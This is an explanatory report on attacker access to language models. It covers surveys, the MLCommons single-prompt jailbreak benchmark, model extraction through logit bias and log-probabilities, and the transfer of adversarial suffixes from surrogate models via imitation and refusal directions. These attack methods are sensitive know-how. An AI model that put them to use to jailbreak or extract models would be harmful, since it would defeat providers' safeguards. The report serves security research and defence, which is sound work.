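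The survey also cannot show which kind of black-box access companies gave. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask whether systems hid their confidence scores, but dropped the question after testers found it too specific. Companies that returned a score for every category therefore gave the same answer as companies that returned a single word. Questions about how easily a company would detect an attack also failed, because the answers clustered around the middle of the scale.

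No later survey appears to have put the same access questions to companies that deploy language models. The closest is the vote behind a well-known list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation, in which about 29 practitioners scored risks by importance. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared that vote with a ranking based on 6,639 reported incidents. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.20, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The practitioners' scores are therefore a weak guide to what gets reported, and the vote did not ask what outsiders can reach. There is still no good estimate of what share of companies expose a language model to strangers, or on what terms.

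### What attackers did in three cases

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used three cases from security practice to examine which methods attackers choose, which is a separate question from what they could reach. Some of the researchers worked at Meta and at the security company Norton, which gave them access to systems that academics rarely see.

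One example is Facebook's defence against spam, which has several layers. The first looks for automated activity and blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. The content classifier comes last. Most researchers attack this classifier, and they usually assume that it is the only defence and that it returns its decision immediately. In practice, spammers whose posts disappear usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get a different response the next time, so it is very hard to estimate a gradient from the system's replies.

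For the second case, Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had processed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, such as a restyled company name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) or a cropped logo (20). Phishers have used such methods for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

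The researchers acknowledge that they could not prove that no attacker had used gradients. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would exclude any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The case is good evidence that simple tricks work and that attackers use them, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more sophisticated.

The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The detectors returned a probability that each page was phishing, and a team succeeded when it got this probability below 0.1 without changing how the page looked. Four teams succeeded on every page with every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 queries had the most efficient attack by the usual measure, query count, but it consisted of two specialists who submitted their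 last entry on day 42, while one person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The team that sent 9,982 queries probably automated the work and spent little effort on it.

The winners put in less effort than the 42 days suggest, because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. The contest still shows why a query count is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes when an attacker can use skill or time in place of queries.

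The paper's title has become a common argument against white-box threat models. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited it for the claim that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. However, citing the paper again adds no new evidence, and its cases come from 2021 and 2022 and concern spam and phishing. In slides for a February 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

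### What researchers had been testing

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and identified the 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% ran their tests on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have long had a reason to fool a classifier. A fifth of the 88 papers included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

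The papers used terms inconsistently. One used "white-box" for an attacker who knew the model and its parameters but not the training data, while another called nearly the same attacker "grey-box". Some black-box attackers had a ready-made surrogate for the target's task, and others had no data from which to build one. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers drop the colour labels and state whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero, and exactly what output the attacker sees. For the ticket assistant, an attacker might have perfect knowledge of the original model, limited knowledge of the refund rules and no knowledge of the filters.

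They also defend research on protections that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because they think such attackers are the most likely. Some of their colleagues would object that this violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Their argument is strongest for a company choosing how to spend a fixed budget. A defence that stops most of today's customers from cheating is worth having, as long as the company doesn't mistake it for protection against a well-informed former employee.

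### Adding cost to the threat model

Of the 88 papers, 27% did not mention cost at all. According to the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, only three gave a figure in dollars, and none measured human effort. They want every threat model to include what an attack costs the attacker and what a defence costs the defender. A designer would weigh the attacker's likely gain against the attacker's cost to judge how likely the attack is. The designer would then combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and compare the risk with the price of a countermeasure.

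Suppose a fraudulent refund from the accounting firm is worth $40 and finding a message that produces one takes 20 hours. Few people would bother for a single refund, but if the same message works from 100 customer accounts, the 20 hours bring in $4,000. The firm might put the chance of this fraud at 10% a year, for an expected annual loss of 0.1 × $4,000 = $400. A better filter at $5,000 a year would not be worth buying for this purpose alone, but it would be worth spending an afternoon programming a limit on automatic refunds.

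This calculation depends on guesses, and the 10% is a guess about people who are trying not to be noticed. Costs also change. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 exchange quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the main expense in such an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not the optimisation. Language models are good at producing variations of a text, so building such a tool has probably become cheaper for text attacks. An estimate based on the hours contestants worked in 2021 could therefore be far too high now.

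Apruzzese and colleagues consider tests against an attacker with perfect knowledge appropriate for research, but they complain that a company cannot tell from such a test which problem to fix first.

### What researchers test now

Attacks on language models have since become a large field of their own. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They work for Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security products. After merging duplicates, they sorted the remaining 2,521 attacks into 507 types.

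The most frequently mentioned attack was the gradient-based one by Zou and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues had tested. It appeared in 376 of the papers, about 40%, under 29 different names. A mention may be only a comparison or a passing reference, but researchers clearly remained interested in gradients after 2022.

Iyer and colleagues arranged the attack types in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals: getting forbidden output, taking over the system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, such as disguising a request or hiding instructions in outside data. About three quarters of the types, 377 of 507, are ways to get forbidden output. The researchers also checked which cells are covered by public benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Three major ones, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered at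 most six of the 24 cells and had none in common. Three more benchmarks added no new cells.

The figure of six in 24 depends on how coverage is counted. The covered cells include those with the most attack types, so coverage rises to about 80% when cells are weighted by the number of attack types they contain. The boundaries between cells are also imprecise. Two of the benchmarks test whether hidden instructions can steal information, but the taxonomy lists no attack type in that cell. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the amount of research on a threat does not show how much it matters. That is fair, but weighting every cell equally does not measure danger any better.

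They also found, more usefully, that none of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, which an outsider can attempt just by sending text. One published attack made a model use up to 46 times as many tokens as normal. If 50 of the accounting firm's 5,000 weekly tickets had that effect, the number of tokens it pays for would rise by 45%, which would suit the vandal who wants to jam the queue.

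The grid does not record what an attacker must know. Iyer and colleagues include attacks that can be carried out through the model's input, and they classify a string found with gradients by what it does, not by how it was found. The grid therefore cannot show how many of the 507 types an attacker could develop without a model's weights. The collection of papers is also incomplete. It contained only eight of the 26 relevant papers cited by an independent survey, though the taxonomy included the techniques from the other 18.

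### One prompt and no second try

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) states its threat model unusually clearly. It describes a test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard measurements for AI. The attacker can send a single prompt and see the reply, but has no access to the weights, the system prompt or any other internals. The attacker cannot hold a conversation or change the prompt after a refusal, and the tested models have no tools.

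The test starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and hate. Each model receives the plain request and versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The main result, called the resilience gap, is

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

where NVR is the share of replies that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. Across eight models, violating replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for rewritten ones, which gives a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The average hides large differences. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones did slightly better under attack than without it. These may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them or benefited from errors in the scoring.

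The automated judge made many scoring errors. On a set of replies that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the violating replies and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. If it flagged acceptable replies at that rate on the benchmark, even a perfect model would appear to fail more than a third of the time, yet the benchmark's overall failure rate under attack was only half that. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of acceptable replies on the benchmark, but nobody knows how much smaller. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

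All eight models are open-weight, so the benchmark applies a black-box threat model to models whose weights anyone can download. Maple and colleagues chose open-weight models because they could keep their prompts secret from model providers, and because the terms of service of proprietary systems may forbid such tests. They plan to include closed systems later. Access is also a problem for outside testers more generally. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of leading AI companies, their access often consists of black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion.

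Allowing only one prompt makes the test cheap and easy to repeat, and it treats every model alike. But it assumes that an attacker who prepares carefully will give up after the first refusal, which seems unlikely. Even the 15.5% of companies that allowed fewer than 100 queries in 2023 generally allowed more than one. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.1865, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.1865)¹⁰, or 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the next. The true figure could be much lower, or higher for an attacker who learns from each refusal. An average over single prompts can't show how often repeated attempts succeed, but Maple and colleagues could give a better estimate from the data they already have by publishing the share of requests for which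 at least one of the techniques worked.

Maple and colleagues partly adapted their attacks by trying different settings on three development models and keeping the ones that succeeded most often. One of the three, a small Qwen model, was also among the eight in the final test, which they acknowledge may have made its result look worse. For the other seven, the benchmark measures how well attacks tuned on other models transfer, as they would for an attacker who practises on a surrogate and has one chance at the target. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, instead built an attacker that could keep trying. It adapted over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself.

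The benchmark also leaves out most of the system around a deployed model. It can overstate the risk, because a filter or an account suspension might stop an attack that works on the model alone. It can also understate the risk, because a tool that issues refunds, for example, gives the attacker something to gain that the model alone does not offer.

The attacker in the benchmark also knows nothing about the model's job. The accounting firm's dishonest customer wants a refund and has no interest in violent crime. This customer can read the published refund terms and remembers which complaint got a friend's money back. The firm would learn very little about its chances against such a person from a good grade on the benchmark.

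## Measurements of what a model's interface gives away

The attacker in the MLCommons benchmark starts with one prompt and no other information. A real attacker can read a great deal about a model before sending a prompt, because a company that sells access to it has to tell customers how to use it. Researchers have also measured a few facts that developers meant to keep secret.

### What anyone can read

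OpenAI publishes a change log that lists new models, interface changes and new prices. On 17 November 2026, for instance, it offered customers 30% off if they could wait up to two hours for a reply and 40% off for waits of up to eight. Many model names include the version's date, and OpenAI also announces when old models will shut down. An attacker who knew that a firm's assistant ran on gpt-5.2-chat-latest could have read that the firm had to switch models by 10 August 2026.

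The documentation also covers some safeguards. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for its newer interface, lists three access programmes for cybersecurity work and explains that requesting one without authorisation returns an error. Anyone reading the page can therefore learn that this barrier exists without probing the system.

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested its abilities and risks. Customers can also observe, for example, which requests the model refuses and how quickly it answers. Prices and speed are weak evidence of a model's size, since larger models generally cost more to run. But a developer can cut prices for other reasons, such as better hardware or a competitor's discount.

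### What developers disclose

The best record of what developers publish is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models and business practices. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in the latest edition, from December 2025.

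Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and vague answers no longer earned points. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computation it used for training. It did not do so in 2025, though it was still among the three top scorers. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

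Facts about the model itself are among the hardest to find. In Stanford CRFM's summary of the results of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information such as the model's size and architecture. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each got at most three of the 34 points for training data, computing power and other resources. System cards mostly cover a model's behaviour, so they do not supply this information. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests.

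The index measures openness to the public, which is different from what an attacker can find out. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download the weights of the models assessed and mount white-box attacks. A company can also earn points for disclosing facts that don't help an attacker, such as its whistleblower policy. Other disclosures that earn points would help an attacker a little, including the default system prompt and the defences against adversarial attacks. A developer that followed Kerckhoffs's principle should be able to publish both without worry.

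There is no sign of a general move towards openness in 2026. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, describes uneven progress and observes that developers increasingly share information in private under recent laws and voluntary commitments. Outsiders may therefore know less than they did in 2024, even if regulators know more.

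### Why output scores reveal a model's width

One of the facts that most developers withhold is the model's width. Just before it produces scores, a language model has condensed everything it has computed about the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector, and h is the width. The last layer of the model is a table of weights, W, with one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the table by the hidden vector gives the logits:

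z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector that the earlier layers compute from it, and z is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in size to measure the widths of models they could not see. A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows the idea. If its hidden vector is (a, b), suppose that its last layer gives token A the score a, token B the score b, token C the score a + b, token D the score 2a − b and token E the score a − b. Three prompts might then produce these scores:

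| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

An outsider sees only the scores. For all five tokens, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. The scores for any further prompt would also be some multiple of the first row plus some multiple of the second. If the five scores could vary freely, the outsider would need five rows before every new one could be calculated from earlier rows. Two rows are enough here, so the width must be two.

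The general statement uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. If the outsider collects the scores from n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. H has only h rows, so the rank of Q cannot exceed h, however large n is. With more than h sufficiently varied prompts, the rank will almost always equal h. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as logits, because subtracting one token's score from another's gives the same result with either.

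Real scores contain rounding errors, so a new list never fits the old ones perfectly. Carlini and colleagues so looked for the point where the mismatch suddenly becomes tiny. They tested the method on six open models of known width, and for five of them the answer was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 although its official width is 768. They then inspected the weights and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

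### One layer of a production model

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens, but it also had a setting, called logit bias, with which a customer could make chosen tokens more or less likely. Used together, these two features revealed enough to work out the remaining scores. OpenAI gave permission for a test on five of its models, with these results:

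| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths because those models were still in use, and the researchers chose not to extract the models' last layers. They recovered the entire last layer of both ada and babbage for less than $20 in total.

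The price is low, but the number of queries is large, up to 40 million for babbage's last layer. Few of the companies that Grosse and colleagues surveyed would have allowed that many. But the width is a property of the provider's model, so an attacker could measure it from a practice account.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the layer "up to symmetries", meaning that they could not determine the actual weights. If someone doubled every weight in the toy model's last layer and halved every number in its hidden vectors, all the scores would stay the same, so an attacker could not tell the two versions apart by querying them. The same is true of any reversible mixing of the numbers in the hidden vector, as long as the last layer undoes it. For a model with a width of 1,024, converting the recovered layer into the real one would require a table of about a million unknown numbers.

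The last layer also holds only a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B, its share is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues did not recover any of the earlier layers, which do most of the computation on the prompt, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. Other researchers had copied whole networks using only queries, but those networks were tiny, had much simpler designs, and accepted numbers as input, whereas a language model accepts only tokens.

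An attacker who wants gradients gains very little from learning the last layer's weights, because computing gradients takes the weights of every layer. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of knowing the last layer. They wanted to prove that an outsider could extract precise information from a large production model, which many people had assumed was of purely academic interest. A competitor who wants a cheap imitation doesn't need any weights, because it can train its own model on the target's replies, as reported copying campaigns have tried to do.

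Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One suggested change was to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be combined. A single optional parameter can therefore change how much a black-box interface reveals.

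### The same leak as a tool for customers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. From nearly 6,000 lists of scores, they estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo's width was between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because errors in the data can only make a model look wider and developers usually choose powers of two.

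Counterexamples weaken the argument about powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Carlini and colleagues knew the exact widths of the GPT-3.5 versions they tested but had agreed to keep them secret, so the only published figure is still a guess.

Finlayson and colleagues then estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo used about seven billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. They acknowledge that the full model could be much larger if it had a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its weights at a time. Others have tried to infer the sizes of secret models from their benchmark results. All such estimates assume that the secret model resembles the public ones, which becomes riskier to assume as developers stop publishing their designs.

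A more useful result is that the scores can reveal changes to a model. The last layer restricts which lists of scores the model can produce, and that restriction works as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on copies of a small open model, Pythia-70M, saved at different points in its training. They could tell which copy had produced a single full list of scores, even without the prompt. A customer with the fingerprint could check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model. If the scores changed but the fingerprint stayed the same, the provider had probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

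The leak would have helped with a problem Rando and colleagues complained about, that products change without notice. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that providers might treat the leak as a feature and keep it. They argued that knowing a model's width does not let a competitor copy the model or improve its own. Carlini and colleagues were hardly more alarmed about the immediate harm, but they recommended closing the leak, and the providers more or less did. Considering the width alone, customers probably lost more from this than developers gained.

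The work of Finlayson and colleagues contains a better argument for closing the leak. Once somebody has paid to collect a model's fingerprint, anyone can use it to obtain the full scores for a new prompt with far fewer queries, roughly 800 instead of 25,000 by their estimate for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. A threat model that assumes every attacker must pay to collect the fingerprint is therefore too optimistic, because one person can publish it. Full scores are also useful for attacks such as attempts to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

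### What scores reveal about the input

Scores depend on the input as well as on the weights, so they can contain information about the input that the reply leaves out. The Apple study *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three open models that accept images. The researchers showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was in it. They then trained simple classifiers to deduce other facts about the picture from the scores for that one word.

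The pictures were computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and ordinary photographs. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What the classifier could see | Colour of the object (chance: 12%) | Size of the object (chance: 50%) | Whether a photo includes a person, when the question was about something else (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal values | 85% | 89% | 94% |
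| Several hundred of the highest scores | 85% | 87% | 92% |
| Only the top 20 scores for each question | 48% | 67% | 58% |
| Two scores, for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 50% |

Some of the questions mentioned the object's colour, which makes the colour column easier to predict. The classifiers could also predict properties not mentioned in the question, but less accurately.

An outsider who sees several hundred scores learns almost as much about the picture as someone who can inspect the model's internal values. An outsider learns much less from 20 scores, the most that OpenAI and Google have offered on their older models. Accuracy is then 58% on a question with two possible answers, which is above chance, as Fedzechkina and colleagues emphasise, but a poor basis for an attack. The result for several hundred scores applies mainly to companies that run an open-weight model on their own servers,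 because vLLM, a popular program for doing this, can return any number of scores.

The attacker in this experiment also needs training data, because the researchers trained the classifiers on pictures whose contents they already knew. With 100 examples the classifiers did better than chance, and accuracy stopped improving after about 5,000. An attacker would need a similar collection of data resembling the victim's, and would have to see the scores for an input that someone else had sent. At the accounting firm, the attacker could be a contractor who monitors the assistant's confidence scores but isn't allowed to read the tickets. Few outsiders are in that position. Customers who query a model with a system prompt they can't see are much more common, and any scores they receive depend partly on that prompt.

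### Which scores the main APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI's support for log-probabilities depends on the model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that all the models they tested, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often ended in a server error. The documentation of AI SDK, a software library that connects programs to many model providers, lists log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 and later models. It also lists temperature, the setting for how randomly a model chooses its tokens, as unsupported for these models.

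Google has also stopped returning scores for some newer models. J_Kvt received scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned scores until that day, when the same request produced an error. The setting for requesting scores is also missing from a newer Google interface, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. Anthropic returns an empty field to customers who ask for Claude's scores through OpenAI's library.

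The newest models of all three companies appear to return only text, although the evidence for Google comes largely from forum posts and for OpenAI from another company's documentation. Nobody could repeat the 2024 measurements on such a model in the same way. Carlini and colleagues had expected that providers would find it hard to hide scores completely, partly because customers want them. Customers do want them, as the forum complaints show, but the providers removed them anyway, though security may not have been the main reason.

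Text alone contains some information about the scores. Someone who asks the same question 1,000 times and gets "yes" 700 times can estimate the probability of "yes" at 70%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. This works badly for unlikely tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a million would appear only about once in a million replies. The rank argument needs accurate scores for thousands of tokens, most of which are about that unlikely or even less likely. Returning only text therefore makes the measurement impractical, but not impossible in principle.

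A firm that keeps using the older Gemini 2.5 Flash because its assistant works well also keeps an interface that returns scores, though customers who read only a drafted reply do not see the scores.

### Fine-tuning as a form of access

Labels such as "black-box" describe what an attacker can see, but some customers can also change the model. With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads example inputs with the desired replies, and the provider trains the model on them using its own servers. The customer can then query a private version of the model but never receives the weights. The accounting firm fine-tunes a model this way every few months with its recent tickets.

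Fine-tuning gives a customer more power than prompting does, because a prompt affects one conversation while fine-tuning changes how the customer's private version of the model responds to every later prompt. An attacker who wants forbidden output needs only that private version. A fine-tuning customer is still less able to train the safeguards away than someone who stole the weights, because the provider can reject suspicious examples, restrict which models customers may train and keep its filters on.

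Fine-tuning a private copy of a model does not change the version anyone else uses. The dishonest customer who wants a refund therefore cannot retrain the firm's assistant from their own account, and can influence it only slightly, by writing tickets. Twenty tickets would be 0.03% of the 65,000 the firm receives in three months.

The service could also give an attacker a better model to practise on than the original. The former support agent who kept some old tickets could use them to fine-tune the same original model through the same service. The result would share most of its properties with the firm's version, though the agent would not have seen the weights of either. A rival with its own archive of complaints could do something similar. How closely the copy matched the real assistant would depend mainly on how closely the attacker's data matched the firm's, so knowledge of the task's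 data would partly replace knowledge of the weights here.

Fine-tuning may also leave traces in a model's scores. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, stores the change to a table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables. For a last layer with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, a LoRA update with an inner size of eight uses about 830,000 numbers, compared with 410 million in the layer itself. Because such a change has a low rank, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that someone with full scores from before and after fine-tuning might recognise it, but they left a practical method for future work. Carlini and colleagues proposed that an attacker could learn how a provider's fine-tuning works by checking whether the last layer changes. Both ideas need scores that the newest models no longer return.

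### Public, inferable and hidden facts

For a leading proprietary model at the end of 2026, an outsider's knowledge looks roughly like this:

| Fact | Status |
|---|---|
| Names, prices, shutdown dates, documented settings | Public |
| Which requests the model usually refuses | Inferable from its replies |
| Width and last layer | Inferable for some models in early 2024; no demonstrated method for text-only interfaces |
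| Total size and architecture | Mostly hidden, with rough guesses possible |
| Training data | Mostly hidden, though outsiders can test guesses about it |
| Weights of the earlier layers | Hidden |

Hidden information can become recoverable without warning, which moves it up this table. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that ordinary customers could recover reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had meant to hide. Information can also become harder to recover, as the model's width did when providers changed their interfaces, which moved it down the table.

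The table covers only the provider's secrets. The accounting firm also has secrets, such as its system prompt, its refund limit and the mix of tickets it receives, and the provider's precautions do little to protect them. No published measurement has recovered the weights needed to compute gradients through a leading proprietary model, so an attacker who wants gradients still has to get them from a surrogate model.

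## Experiments that compare attackers with different access

An attacker who gets gradients from a surrogate model needs the attack to transfer to the target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings of gibberish they had prepared on small open models also stopped GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some other models from refusing harmful requests. If such strings worked on every model, keeping the weights secret would give almost no protection. Transfer was much less reliable in later experiments, and some of the most successful attacks did not need gradients.

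### Transfer from open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models. They used the same surrogates as Zou and colleagues, which were combinations of the Vicuna and Guanaco models. The attacker had full access to the surrogates and none to the targets, and could spend up to 24 hours of computing on each string. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully, and the researchers reported the gain from adding the string:

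ΔASR = ASR with the string − ASR without it

The strings worked on some models and failed on others. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the average gain was zero, with negative gains counted as zero. All three had been trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models fine-tuned only on examples of good replies were much easier to attack. Strings also failed to transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, although the two are very closely related.

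Access to the target's weights did not always help much either. When Meade and colleagues optimised three strings directly on Llama2-13B-Chat, the average gain was only four percentage points, so an attacker using this method on that model did little better with the weights than an attacker without them.

They also repeated the test on OpenAI's models, where the strings transferred to GPT-3.5 but very little to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from this because a closed system's updates and filters are hidden.

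Researchers have since learned more about why attacks transfer between some pairs of models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent the 10,329 resulting prompts to 20 open models. They collected ten replies to each prompt from each model, and another model scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful). They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores. They counted a jailbreak as successful on a target model if its best reply scored at least 0.5, a criterion generous to the attacker.

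To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used each model's internal values to find the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in a set of 10,000 harmless prompts. The similarity is the number of neighbours the models share divided by the number that appear on either list. If one model's three nearest neighbours for a prompt were A, B and C, and the other's were B, C and D, the similarity would be 2/4, or 0.5. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the highly similar pairs, but they also transferred between some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity does not guarantee safety.

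An outsider can increase this similarity for a proprietary model but cannot measure it, because measuring it requires the target's internal values. Angell and colleagues had one model answer 52,000 harmless requests and trained a model from a different family to imitate the answers. In the pair that gained most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks prepared on the imitating model after this training worked better on the original than jailbreaks prepared on it before.

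The attacker in this experiment sends the target no harmful requests until the attack is ready, so a provider that looks for suspicious content would have little to notice. The attack takes 52,000 queries, far more than most companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues allowed, though an attacker could send them from a practice account. All the targets were open models without a provider's filters. It is still unknown how much imitation helps against a leading proprietary system, but imitation is one possible explanation for the early results. Vicuna, one of the surrogates whose strings transferred to GPT-3.5, is itself an imitation trained on ChatGPT's replies.

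The choice of string matters too. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 strings on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then looked at what the strings did to a model's "refusal direction", which is the difference between its average internal values on harmful and on harmless prompts:

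v = (average on harmful prompts) − (average on harmless prompts)

Suppose a toy model has two internal values that average (4, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 0). If a harmful request produces the values (3, 2), its dot product with the refusal direction is 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 9. If adding a string changes the values to (1, 3), the dot product falls by 6 to 3, which means the request has moved away from refusal. The string also raises the second value by 1, a change unrelated to refusal.

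Strings with a large push transferred best, both to other requests and to other models. Requests that started with a low product were easier to jailbreak. The sideways movement mattered less, and its effect varied by model. In all four models, similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string made for one worked on the other.

Ball and colleagues also found that strings can transfer better in one direction than in the other. Strings made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen did on Llama. This suggests that an attacker would do better with a surrogate at least as robust as the target, but Ball and colleagues illustrate the effect with only one pair of models.

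*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes a stronger claim for the importance of surrogates. It says that no black-box method exists for making universal jailbreaks that work on large frontier models. A universal jailbreak works with any harmful request. If the claim is right, an outsider who wants one has to prepare it on an open model. The claim may hold for automated methods that produce a reusable string, but the British government's testers were finding universal jailbreaks in leading models around the same time.

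### Counting computation and readability

Most comparisons of attacks don't limit how much computing power each method uses or how strange its text can be. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks under the same limits in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. The attacker could send only one message per attempt, could not change the system prompt and had to get past a filter for unnatural text. They tested the attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests and used a judge model to classify replies as harmful or not.

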